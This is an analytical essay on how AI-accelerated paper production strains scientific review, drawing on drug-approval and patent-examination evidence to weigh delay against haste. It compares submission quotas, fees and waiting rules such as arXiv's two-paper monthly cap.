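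When researchers test so many pairs, some will look related by chance. If they test 100 factors that have nothing to do with depression, about five will pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, and those are the ones they are likely to publish. Suchak and colleagues corrected for this in 28 papers that each linked one factor to depression, and only 13 of the links remained significant. The other 15 may still be true, but the papers gave too little reason to believe them. The surge coincided with the spread of chatbots, though Suchak and colleagues could not show that AI wrote the papers.

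*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* calls unreliable but plausible work of this kind "epistemic pollution" and distinguishes it from fraud because much of it is merely negligent. It is unclear how much damage this work does later. Wang and colleagues found strong evidence that AI has increased the number of papers and reviews, but much less direct evidence that these papers and reviews distort later research.

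### An experiment that produced months of reviewing

A backlog of weak papers is a nuisance that better filters would reduce, but Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University created a backlog in which most of the papers may be good. In the summer of 2026, they had groups of AI agents work on optimization theory, their own subject, and on areas of physical science that their colleagues study.

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave the agents a subject, which could be as narrow as one type of quantum algorithm or as wide as a whole field. They also provided research papers, software and permission to find more of both. They asked for substantial, original and correct results, and told the agents to keep working after reaching a publishable one. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result. Gusev and Bernal Neira contributed no scientific ideas and corrected no science, but they chose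 when to ask for papers and which of the agents' topics to write up.

The researchers used models that anyone could buy, mainly GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with GPT-5.6 Sol for the earliest runs. Everything ran on one machine under four subscriptions costing $800 a month in total. At pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000. They spent much of the calendar time waiting for usage limits to reset. In one run, the agents wrote more notes in a day than the researchers could read in a week.

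The agents produced material for 45 papers, including 22 complete drafts, and proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments in catalysis. The drafts and supporting documents came to 1,699 pages. Most of the claimed advances were ordinary, such as a sharper version of a known bound. A few were more ambitious, and one draft claimed to disprove a published conjecture.

Gusev and Bernal Neira allowed three working days to check each of the 53 items for correctness, novelty and usefulness. That comes to about 160 working days, or more than seven months of one person's time, and they think three days is more likely to be too short than too long. If 1,000 people each repeated the experiment once, they would have material for 45,000 papers, more than arXiv received in September 2026.

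The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. This is encouraging but proves little about the rest, because they did not check a random sample. Even if they had checked ten randomly chosen drafts and found no major error, as many as a quarter of all drafts could plausibly contain one. Some results have Lean proofs, but the researchers had not yet confirmed that the formal statements match the drafts. The agents themselves had caught every known error, including the faulty certificates for optimization problems. After repairing the certificate program, they reran it on all 289 problems and certified 203.

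Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an earlier project with a much lower yield, a partly automated search through 700 Erdős problems that flagged 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful. The project used older models on harder problems, but nobody could have picked out those 13 without checking the others.

### How reliable review was before AI

Peer review did not work well even before it was overloaded. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, researchers planted errors or weaknesses in manuscripts, and reviewers found between a quarter and a third of them. Training reviewers helped little. Suppose 10 papers in 100 have one serious error each, and a reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of spotting it. Two independent reviewers would catch about half of the errors, so about five flawed papers would get through, compared with ten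 if nobody reviewed them. On these assumptions, review is worth having, but some flawed papers would get through even with it, and losing it would double their number.

Even before language models could write papers, researchers often failed to reproduce published results. Large projects replicated 36 per cent of the results they tested in psychology and 61 per cent in experimental economics. In a 2018 study cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, researchers requested the data and code behind 204 *Science* articles and reproduced the findings of 26 per cent.

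AI has not obviously changed the literature as a whole, either. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and concluded that language models still had a limited overall effect on research. It mostly measured language, such as range of vocabulary and density of scientific terms, so it can't rule out a rise in false results. Its data also end before the surge of 2026.

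Many papers have few readers. In *The decline in the concentration of citations* (2009), Larivière, Gingras and Archambault found that about 12 per cent of medical papers, about 27 per cent of papers in the natural sciences and engineering, and over 80 per cent of humanities papers had no citations after five years. People read papers that they never cite, but an error in a paper that nobody uses does little harm, and checking it is mostly a waste of time.

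This suggests checking papers when someone wants to rely on them instead of when they appear. In the earlier example, a field produced 200 papers a month, which needed 1,200 hours of review, but its reviewers had only 500 hours. If people rely on only one paper in five, checking just those would take 240 hours, about half the time reviewers have.

People can rely on a paper without telling anyone. A doctor may act on an abstract, and a researcher pooling dozens of small studies to estimate a drug's effect may include one that hardly anyone has read. If that study is wrong, its error feeds into an estimate that many people trust.

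## What delay costs and what haste costs

A backlog does harm if people lose something while they wait, or if errors get through and hurt someone. Hardly anyone has measured either harm for scientific papers. The best evidence comes from medicines, where economists have been estimating both harms since the 1970s, and from patents, where two researchers studied what examiners do when they have less time.

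### The drugs that never reached patients

Before 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse. That year Congress also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people. The reform followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the old law.

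Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 drug law, he used data from the earlier years to fit a model that predicted new drugs mainly from market size. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

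A comparison with Britain, which did not pass this law, gives a smaller effect than Peltzman's model. The United States introduced 13 per cent more new compounds than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but about half as many as Britain between 1966 and 1971. That is a relative fall of 54 per cent, compared with 66 per cent in the model for the same years. Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the effect, because many British drugs came from companies that also needed American sales.

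To judge whether most of these drugs would have worked, Peltzman looked at sales of new drugs before 1962. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, sales would have dropped within a few years as doctors learned from experience, but they hardly dropped. He put the benefit from a typical year's new drugs at $43 million in their first year on sale, and the money wasted on ineffective ones at $0.4 million. Overall, he estimated that the law cost patients between $330 million and $400 million a year, about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions. He warned readers to treat these numbers as orders of magnitude.

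Peltzman's estimate of waste depends heavily on doctors being able to tell from experience whether a drug works. Often they can't, because many patients get better anyway and doctors tend to credit the prescription, which is why medicine needs controlled trials. The paper also leaves out the law's effect on safety. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children, so preventing even one similar disaster would change the balance a good deal. The finding that fewer new drugs appeared is therefore more secure than the conclusion that patients were worse off.

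### What faster review gained

In 1992 Congress tried to shorten the wait for new drugs with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay the FDA to review their applications and the FDA commits to deadlines. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to compare the gains from earlier access with the harm from drugs that later proved unsafe.

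They estimated that faster review saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost at most 56,000. They made the second figure deliberately pessimistic by attributing to the Act every safety withdrawal among the drugs submitted under it, and by assuming that no patient benefited from any of those drugs. Even so, the estimated gains were at least two and a half times the losses.

However, the method favours speed in two ways. Philipson and colleagues counted harm only from drugs that left the market, but a drug that stays on sale with a new warning may also have injured people. They also inferred benefits from sales, so an expensive drug that barely works can look valuable. I would trust the direction of the result more than the ratio.

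The fees also paid for more reviewers. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that the extra staff improved the FDA's performance. In Naito's terms, the Act raised C, so the FDA could decide sooner without necessarily spending less time on each drug. The Act is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a journal decides sooner by reading less.

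### Approvals just before a deadline

The new deadlines let researchers look for haste. The FDA promised to decide on 90 per cent of ordinary applications within ten months, and many approvals came just before the deadline. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had far more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times.

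The FDA then found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five serious warnings but said that the FDA's own records had gaps too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports corrected figures showing that 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so a handful of disputed cases could noticeably change the percentages.

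The argument continued over a larger follow-up study in 2012. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected errors in its data, allowed for other differences between the drugs, and found that the link with deadlines was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both sides had an interest in the result.

Later evidence supports a link between approval deadlines and safety problems but complicates the explanation. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Drugs approved near a deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs, but drugs reviewed in under 200 days had them at less than half the rate of the rest.

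The fastest reviews did not have the worst record, which suggests that speed alone did not cause the problems. Reviewers probably finish easy cases quickly and argue over doubtful ones until the deadline forces a decision. The deadline might cause some bad approvals, or the drugs approved just before it might have been doubtful all along. It is hard to tell which from the data, because nobody assigns deadlines to drugs at random.

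Downing and colleagues also show how much a check before release can miss. According to The Hospitalist, 71 of the 222 drugs, or 32 per cent, had at least one safety event over a typical follow-up of nearly 12 years. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Another six months of review would probably not have revealed a side effect that took four years of ordinary use to notice. Most of these events were new warnings, and only three drugs left the market.

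Cancer drugs show the same pattern at greater speed. Between 2011 and 2020, the FDA gave 52 new cancer drugs accelerated approval, which relies on early signs of benefit. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026), 36 of them later needed some safety action, and two left the market for safety reasons. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* (2026) found that trial reports available at approval tend to understate how much more harm a new drug does than the treatment it is compared with. Because these errors tend to run in one direction, they don't average out, and doctors should expect to learn of more harm later.

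### What examiners do with less time

Patent offices show the effects of haste more clearly, because the time examiners get for each application varies for reasons that have little to do with the application itself. The US Patent Office presumes that an invention deserves a patent, so an examiner must grant one unless they find a reason to refuse, usually by searching for earlier inventions. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, put the average review time at 19 hours per application, including the reading, the search and all correspondence.

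Frakes and Wasserman used 1.4 million applications to follow individual patent examiners through promotions. Each promotion cuts the time an examiner is allowed per application by about 10 to 15 per cent. For an application in artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade studied to 23.4 at the highest. Because the study compared examiners with themselves at earlier grades, faster promotion of lenient examiners could not explain the results.

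Frakes and Wasserman found that promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, and that the additional patents were of below-average quality. The examiners also made fewer of the rejections that take longest to justify. Between the lowest and highest grades, an examiner's grant rate rose by about 19 percentage points, or about 10 after adjusting for years of experience. Promotion to the top grades brings less supervision as well as less time, which could explain some of the increase, but grant rates also rose after promotions that left supervision unchanged.

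Drug companies often patent secondary features of a medicine, such as the dose or whether it comes as a capsule, and these patents can keep cheaper generic versions off the market for years. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) later estimated the effects of giving patent examiners 50 per cent more time on one year's worth of these applications. They estimated that generic drugs would arrive earlier by a combined 16.9 years, and that the savings on lawsuits alone would exceed the cost of the extra examiner time. The main uncertainty is whether companies would develop fewer new drugs if they expected generic competition sooner. They estimated such losses too, and concluded that whether the extra time would be worthwhile overall depends on how large those losses are.

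An applicant may wait several years for those 19 hours of work, so most of the delay is time spent in line. Ten more hours of examination would hardly lengthen the wait if the office hired enough people to do the extra work. Otherwise, every application further back in line would wait longer too.

Japan may soon face this problem. The Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026) records 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, up from 30,507 in November. Naito notes that the trade press linked the surge to the use of AI to draft applications, though the figures don't show the cause and one month is weak evidence of a trend.

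The surge had not reached the examiners by the end of the year. Applicants in Japan have three years after filing to request an examination, and they made 19,914 requests in December, only 6.2 per cent more than a year earlier. The average wait for a first response was still 9.1 months, according to Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026). If applicants eventually request examination for about three-quarters of the additional 51,700 or so applications, roughly the usual ratio, they will add about two months' worth of ordinary work. But the share could be lower, because someone who filed hundreds of machine-written applications might drop most of them before paying for examination.

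### Two announcements in the spring of 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors had to decide within days whether to believe new results. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study, purportedly covering 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals, that linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. The study led the World Health Organization to pause the hydroxychloroquine arm of its trial.

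Other researchers soon noticed oddities, such as more deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded by then. Surgisphere, the company that supplied the data, would not give independent reviewers the full dataset. The trial arm resumed on 3 June, and three of the four authors retracted the paper the next day.

The British RECOVERY trial, which was testing the same drug, handled the warning better. Its independent monitoring committee reviewed the trial's unpublished results, saw no reason to stop, and let recruitment continue. On 5 June the investigators reported that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths. The false paper deprived nobody of an effective treatment, but only because the drug did not work.

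Eleven days later, the RECOVERY team announced in a press release that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and a fifth among others receiving oxygen. Britain's health service adopted the treatment the same day. A preprint followed on 22 June and the journal article on 17 July. The American surgeon Atul Gawande objected that, after the recent retractions, it was unacceptable to promote results by press release without a paper.

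His objection was reasonable, but waiting would have killed people. Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators. For every 1,000 of these patients who went without it during the 31 days before journal publication, about 125 would have died unnecessarily. NHS England later estimated that the drug had saved about a million lives worldwide by March 2021, but that total covers nine months of use, and early release accounts for only part of it.

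The hydroxychloroquine paper had passed peer review and the dexamethasone announcement had not, so waiting for peer review would have let through the false result and held back the true one. A better guide was whether anyone outside the team could look at the evidence. RECOVERY had a public protocol, patients assigned at random across the health service, and a committee that could inspect the data, while Surgisphere's database had nothing comparable.

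### A rule for releasing or waiting

To weigh these costs, suppose an unchecked finding is right with probability p. If it is right, people gain b for every month they can use it. If it is wrong, using it does harm h every month until someone discovers the mistake. It may also do one-time, irreversible harm H, such as deaths in the first days or the loss of a trial that nobody can restart. Assume that checking takes T months and catches every error.

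Waiting gives up an expected benefit of Tpb. Releasing now risks an expected harm of (1 − p)(Th + H). Release is therefore better when

T[pb − (1 − p)h] > (1 − p)H.

For example, if b = 10, h = 20, T = 6 and p = 0.9, the expected gain is 9 a month and the expected harm is 2, so releasing six months early gives a net gain of 42. The right-hand side is 0.1 × H, so early release is better unless H exceeds 420. If p is 0.6 instead, the expected gain is 6 a month and the expected harm is 8, so early release gives a net loss of 12 over six months, and waiting is better even if H is zero.

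Without irreversible harm, the answer depends only on whether p is greater than h/(b + h), which is two-thirds here because acting on a false result does twice as much harm as acting on a true one does good. The replication projects mentioned earlier confirmed 61 per cent of results in experimental economics and 36 per cent in psychology, so a typical finding in either field would fail this test if the ratio of harm to benefit were the same. A theorem almost always passes because h and H are usually close to zero, so even a doubtful proof is worth releasing if readers know its status.

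The answer is sensitive to p, which discoverers will often overestimate. Suppose H is 200 and a company thinks p is 0.9, but it is really 0.6. The company expects releasing at once to do 22 units of good, but the true expected result is a loss of 92 units. Someone without a stake in the finding should therefore estimate p when H is large.

Real checks also miss errors. If a check catches only a share q of them, the rest will do their irreversible harm whether people wait or not. The right-hand side then shrinks to (1 − p)qH, which makes waiting harder to justify. Peer reviewers found about 30 per cent of planted errors in the trials described earlier. With q = 0.3 and p = 0.9, waiting six months for review is worthwhile only if H exceeds 1,400, compared with 420 for a check that catches every error.

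The rule assumes that only false findings do harm, so it doesn't fit an attack on encryption that is dangerous because it works. That kind of finding needs a disclosure deadline instead. The rule also assumes that the checking time, T, is the same whether or not the finding is released first. Release could shorten T if many people read the paper, or lengthen it if the producer loses interest in checking.

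### What a backlog does to the choice

A backlog lengthens T, which can reverse the decision. The table uses the same b and h as before, with H = 200. Positive numbers mean releasing now is better than waiting.

| Months until the check is complete | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13 | −82 |
| 3 | +1 | −86 |
| 6 | +22 | −92 |
| 24 | +148 | −128 |

For the finding that is probably right, it is worth waiting one month for a check but not six, because the loss from waiting grows every month while the irreversible harm stays the same. In the earlier example of a field whose output doubled, reviewers were nearly 17 months behind after a year. Holding back a paper with p = 0.9 for 17 months would make sense only if H exceeded 1,190.

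A longer backlog makes releasing doubtful findings early worse, since a mistake goes on doing harm until someone checks it. It also makes holding everything back worse, because the field loses more good results.

The case for a general limit on release is strongest when reviewers are badly behind, but that is also when delaying findings that are probably right does the most harm. A cap helps if it shortens the wait for the papers it allows, as Naito intends, but does little good if the papers it excludes wait somewhere else.

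### Checking the most important findings first

Reviewers who can't check everything soon can still reduce the loss from delay by choosing what to check first. Suppose one finding loses 60 units of benefit for every month before its release and takes one month to check. Another loses 5 a month and takes five months. Checking both takes six months in either order. If reviewers start with the slower one because it arrived first, the total loss is 5 × 5 + 60 × 6, or 385 units. If they start with the quicker one, it is 60 × 1 + 5 × 6, or 90.

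A single team of reviewers does best to divide each finding's monthly loss from waiting by the months needed to check it, and to start with the highest result. For a finding already in public use, the monthly loss is the expected harm from leaving a possible error uncorrected, (1 − p)h, where p is the probability that the finding is correct and h is the monthly harm if it is wrong. Under this rule, a paper that doctors have started to follow goes to the front of the queue, and an unread paper can wait indefinitely.

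The FDA already gives priority review to drugs that promise a significant improvement, aiming to decide on them in six months instead of ten. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites a study in which drug uses with priority review gave patients a median gain of 0.175 quality-adjusted life years, or about nine weeks in full health. The median gain under ordinary review was 0.007, or about two and a half days. Priority drugs were also twice as likely to need label changes later, but patients gained far more in return for that risk.

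The FDA authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States even faster, on 11 December 2020, three weeks after the application. Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that the accelerated approval of vaccines that year had unprecedented net benefits. The FDA kept the large trial and mostly removed the waiting around it, which is the part of any delay that can be given up with the least loss.

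Ordering by stakes also has problems. About 55 per cent of new drugs on average, and 68 per cent in 2021, received priority review, and when most items have priority, the queue works much like an ordinary one. Pressure can also distort the order. The 2026 review of FDA decisions cites research in which drugs for diseases with more media attention and wealthier advocacy groups were approved faster. If a journal asked authors to rate the importance of their own papers, they would have an incentive to call them urgent.

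Someone also has to judge the stakes. Naito's objection that judging content uses up the hours it is meant to save therefore applies here too, but less strongly than it does to filtering. A reader can see in minutes that a paper recommends a change in the treatment of heart attacks, but finding out whether the recommendation is sound takes perhaps weeks.

### Delay on the scale of the whole future

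All of this treats a month of lost benefit as a serious cost. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that on a long enough view even enormous delays hardly matter, which is nearly the opposite of saying that technology should advance as fast as possible. He reached this conclusion even though, by his reasoning, if people eventually settle other star systems, every second of delay forgoes a vast number of good lives those systems could have supported.

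Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades. Suppose the future would stay equally good for a billion years if humanity survives. A ten-year delay then loses one part in 100 million of the future's value, while a disaster that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects destroys all of it. Lowering the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point does as much good as avoiding a delay of ten million years. So someone who wants the greatest total of good lives should care far more about safety than about speed.

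This depends on giving possible future people the same weight as those alive now, which many philosophers reject. Bostrom himself noted that speed matters much more to someone who cares mainly about people who already exist, since a medicine that comes 50 years late will be too late for most of them. Dexamethasone, for example, saved about a million people, all of whom were already alive in 2020.

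Even someone who accepts the argument needs to know whether pacing lowers the risk. On the same assumptions, slowing all findings by one year would be justified if it lowered the chance of an existential disaster by more than one in a billion. If it raised the chance by one in a billion, the added risk would do as much harm as the delay itself. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the answer depends on having a good reason to expect pacing to lower the risk or to raise it.

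Delaying the release of a method for making a new pathogen could plausibly prevent a catastrophe by giving people time to prepare. But slowing a vaccine or a better way to detect outbreaks could just as plausibly contribute to one, and a general limit would slow both kinds of finding. A theorem about prime gaps or a study of consumer habits has no obvious effect on human survival, so only the ordinary drawbacks of delay remain to be considered.

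## How quotas, fees and waiting rules work

To release findings only as fast as people can check them, institutions need a rule for which ones wait. They can limit how many papers each person submits, charge for every submission, or send the most demanding submissions by a slower route.

### arXiv's cap and the month that followed

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit at most two new papers per calendar month. Since 2024, it has also limited each person to three papers under consideration at once. A rejected paper still counts toward the monthly limit because a moderator had to spend time on it (闻乐, 2026). The monthly limit applies to everyone in every subject, and Boboris expects it to give arXiv time to improve its moderation tools.

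Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, gave the reason in a statement that Gault (2026) quotes. He said a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which could delay good papers by days or weeks.

arXiv still received a record 42,152 papers in October, 4.4 per cent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October tends to be a busier month. In 2024 the total rose by some 17 per cent between September and October, to about 24,000. A similar rise in 2026 would have brought about 47,000 papers, so the cap may have prevented or postponed about 5,000, though one earlier year is a weak guide. Because the cap is meant to protect moderators, a fall in the number of support tickets per paper,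 or a shorter wait for good papers, would be better evidence that it works than the total number of submissions. The September papers generated almost 9,000 tickets, about two for every nine papers.

### Why a limit on each person may not limit the total

The cap of two papers a month directly affects few people. It allows 16 papers in eight months, and in mathematics fewer than one author in 200 posted even ten in the first eight months of 2026. Some authors will finish three papers in the same month, but most average well below the limit.

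Suppose 30,000 people submit one paper a month each and 1,000 people submit ten each, for a total of 40,000. If everyone obeys a cap of two papers a month and nothing else changes, the total falls to 32,000. But the same 31,000 people could submit 62,000 papers without breaking the rule. The total rises from 32,000 back to 40,000 if 8,000 new people submit one paper each, or if each prolific author finds four co-authors with unused allowances to submit the other eight papers.

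arXiv's limit is easy to get around because it applies only to the person who submits the paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid it by having different members submit. An organization could do the same. One OpenAI employee would have needed 30 years to post the 722 October papers on arXiv under the cap, but 361 employees could have done it in a month.

Newcomers can also increase the total number of submissions. Since January, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. Previously, an academic email address was enough. The requirement slows the arrival of new submitters, but it is hardest on outsiders who know nobody in the field.

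Other institutions count differently, as the table shows. The journal limits come from *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026).

| Institution | Limit | Whose allowance a submission uses |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 a month | The submitter's |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 6 grant applications a year | Every principal investigator's |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* | 3 a year from January 2027, with at most 2 rejections without review | Every listed author's |
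| *The Accounting Review* | 8 new papers in any 24 months | Each author's |
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | An annual quota | Each author's, by a formula designed for co-authored papers |

The NIH, the main American funder of medical research, introduced its limit on applications in September 2025. One investigator had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, and the agency suspected that AI had written some of the applications it was receiving in bulk. It acknowledged that few investigators averaged more than six a year. Teams cannot avoid the limit by taking turns to submit, because an application counts against everyone who leads it. They could list one of the leaders as an ordinary collaborator, but that person would give up formal credit for running the project.

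A limit of six applications affects a grant applicant more than a limit of two preprints a month affects a author. If each application has an independent one-in-five chance of success, six give an investigator a 74 per cent chance of at least one grant. If the odds are one in ten, that chance falls to 47 per cent. When money is short, a researcher whose salary depends on grants has a good reason to apply more often, even without AI. The NIH also counts a revised application as a new one, so an investigator who follows reviewers' advice and reapplies uses up another of the six.

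### What a quota can find out that a fee cannot

Quotas can do more than reduce volume because authors, unlike the editor in Achim's model, often know which of their papers are strongest.

Under a quota, authors need to know only which of their papers are better, not how good each one is. This helps because they judge absolute quality badly. Lawford cites a survey at a large computer science conference where the median author expected a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, but only about 25 per cent of papers were accepted. At another conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Overconfident authors will pay a fee that should have deterred them, but a quota still makes them choose among their papers.

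If the values of an author's papers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best K of M papers have an average value of

1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1)).

If paper quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and authors with a quota of two submit their best papers, the expected average quality of those two is 0.70 for an author with four papers, 0.86 with ten and 0.93 with twenty. If AI lets authors write more papers, reviewers therefore receive the same number of submissions but better ones, even if the typical paper is no better than before.

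arXiv's rule gets less of this benefit than it could, because unused places expire at the end of the month. An author with one weak paper ready on 30 November gives up nothing by submitting it. With an allowance of 24 a year, the same author would have to consider whether a better paper might need the place later. A yearly allowance would also let someone post three good papers at once after a quiet spring. Its drawback is that moderators could receive 24 weak papers from one person on 1 January, so arXiv would still need a limit on papers under consideration.

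### When a quota does at least as well as a fee

Lawford compares the two rules when they are expected to bring in the same number of papers. Suppose two authors have ten papers each, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and reviewers have time for four. Under a quota, each author submits their best two, and the average value of the submitted papers is 0.864.

A fee that discourages authors from submitting anything worth less than 0.8 brings in four papers on average, with an average value of 0.90, so it does better than the quota. It is more flexible, because an author with five excellent papers can submit all five, and one with no good papers submits none.

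This advantage shrinks if the fee affects the authors differently. The quota does at least as well when

σ² + 2γ ≥ K(M − K) / (M²(M + 1)).

K is the number of places each author has, and M is the number of papers each has written. An author's cut-off is the share of their papers that the fee deters, σ² is the variance of the cut-offs across authors, and γ is the covariance between the cut-offs and the general quality of the authors' work. If each author has ten papers and two places, the right-hand side is about 0.0145. The table assumes that both authors are equally good, so γ is zero.

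| Rule | Papers from the richer author | Papers from the poorer author | σ² | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee that deters both equally | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Fee that deters the poorer author more | 3 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.875 |
| Fee that excludes the poorer author | 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Quota | 2 | 2 | not applicable | 0.864 |

In the third row, the richer author submits papers worth as little as 0.6, while the poorer author does not submit even their best work.

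The result also depends on which author writes better papers. If every paper by the poorer author in the second row is worth 0.1 more, then γ is 0.005, the left-hand side rises to 0.02, and the quota does better than the fee, 0.914 to 0.90. If the richer author's papers are better instead, the fee does better, 0.95 to 0.914, because it gives that author more places.

When authors are equally good and the fee excludes nobody, a quota selects better papers than a fee once the standard deviation of authors' sensitivity to the fee reaches about 15 per cent of the average. Research budgets surely vary by much more than that, so a quota probably selects better papers than a single fee for everyone. This assumes that authors can rank their own work. If their rankings were pure guesswork, a quota would only limit volume.

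Fees also become harsher as papers become easier to produce, because a journal has to keep raising its fee to hold the number of submissions steady. Suppose a journal has time for two papers per author, and half of the authors are twice as sensitive to the fee as the rest. When everyone has four papers, the more sensitive half submit 1.3 each on average and the others 2.7. When everyone has eight, the fee excludes the more sensitive half entirely. Lawford notes that this complete exclusion depends on a limit to how valuable a paper can be. Without that limit, poorer authors would still pay to submit an occasional exceptional paper.

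### Where the papers go when a journal charges

Economists have long experience with submission fees. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) reports a July 2026 census of the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept papers from anyone. Of these, 113, or 22.6 per cent, charge for submission. The share is 68 per cent among the top 50 and 2 per cent among the bottom 50. The median fee is $143. Of 66 journals that also appear in a 2019 list, 23 had raised their fee and only one had lowered it without abolishing it.

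A fee of this size would restore some of the cost that AI has removed. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced material for 45 papers on subscriptions costing $800 a month, and submitting all 45 at the median fee would cost $6,435. That would make most people consider which papers were worth submitting, although a company releasing results for publicity would hardly notice the expense.

A journal that charges a fee may only be moving refereeing to other journals. Suppose a fee deters 100 submissions, each of which would have needed two referees' reports. If all 100 papers go to another journal that also needs two reports per paper, and would not have gone there otherwise, referees still write 200 reports. If 30 of the papers are withdrawn instead, referees write 60 fewer. Fourie concludes that fees reduce total refereeing only when authors stop submitting, try fewer journals, or move to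 journals that need fewer reports per paper.

The amount of work therefore depends on the number of attempts per paper. If half of all failed attempts lead to another, and an author tries at most five journals, the average paper goes through 1.94 attempts. If every failure leads to another attempt, it goes through five. A fee that lowered the share who carry on from 50 to 40 per cent would cut the average to 1.65, saving about 15 per cent of the work. Some of the saving could come from good papers reaching the right journal sooner, since an author who skips a hopeless attempt at a famous journal saves everyone time.

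No one knows how often this happens, because the census records prices but not what authors did next. After changing a fee, journals could find out by tracking what happens to rejected and deterred papers. arXiv's cap raises the same question, because an author who reaches the monthly limit can post the next paper on another server.

The timing of payment matters too. Many open-access journals charge only for papers they accept, which does little to ration review because authors risk no money by submitting weak papers. A fee paid in advance discourages weak submissions, but it also stops people who don't have the money at the time, even if they would get a refund later.

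Fees can pay for reviewing as well as limit how much is needed. If a journal sends half of its submissions to two referees each, it needs an average of one report per submission, so a $143 submission fee could pay $143 for each report. Only ten journals in the census reported paying referees in any form. It is uncertain whether payment would persuade busy people to review more or just reward those who already do.

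### Making heavy submissions wait

Quotas and per-paper fees both give authors a reason to put more into each submission. If an author combines five short papers into one long one, a referee may have nearly as much to read as before. Naito's scheme therefore limits both the number of submissions and the work each one creates.

The scheme starts with a score based on features a computer can count. For a patent application, these could be the number of claims, the length of the description and the number of earlier works cited. The office divides each count by the median for past applications in the field, raises any result below 1 to 1, and multiplies the three results. An application at or below the median on all three counts scores 1, and one at twice the median on all three scores 8. An application with ten times the median length but very few claims or citations scores 10, because a low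 count does not offset a high one.

The office also caps its reviewers' total time, for example at 100 hours a week. Ordinary submissions join the queue directly. Anything over the score limit or the submitter's allowance has to take a slower route. That route must use no reviewer time and impose a separate cost on every submission.

In Naito's example of such a route, someone waits in an office where staff check their identity at the start and the end. The wait is two hours multiplied by the ratio of the submission's score to the limit. A submission at eight times the limit therefore takes 16 hours, which the person can split into sessions. They then receive a code that admits that one submission. A company sending 100,000 applications this way would have to pay for at least 200,000 hours of waiting, or about 100 people working full time for a year.

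The waiting room would deter mass filing of nearly worthless applications but not of valuable ones. If an application is worth $10,000 to a company, its score is twice the limit, and the company pays someone $30 an hour to wait, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours before the company gave up. Naito proposes the waiting room only to show that a suitable route can exist. He suggests that journals and private platforms first try the allowance, the score and the cap on reviewers' time, which are less burdensome.

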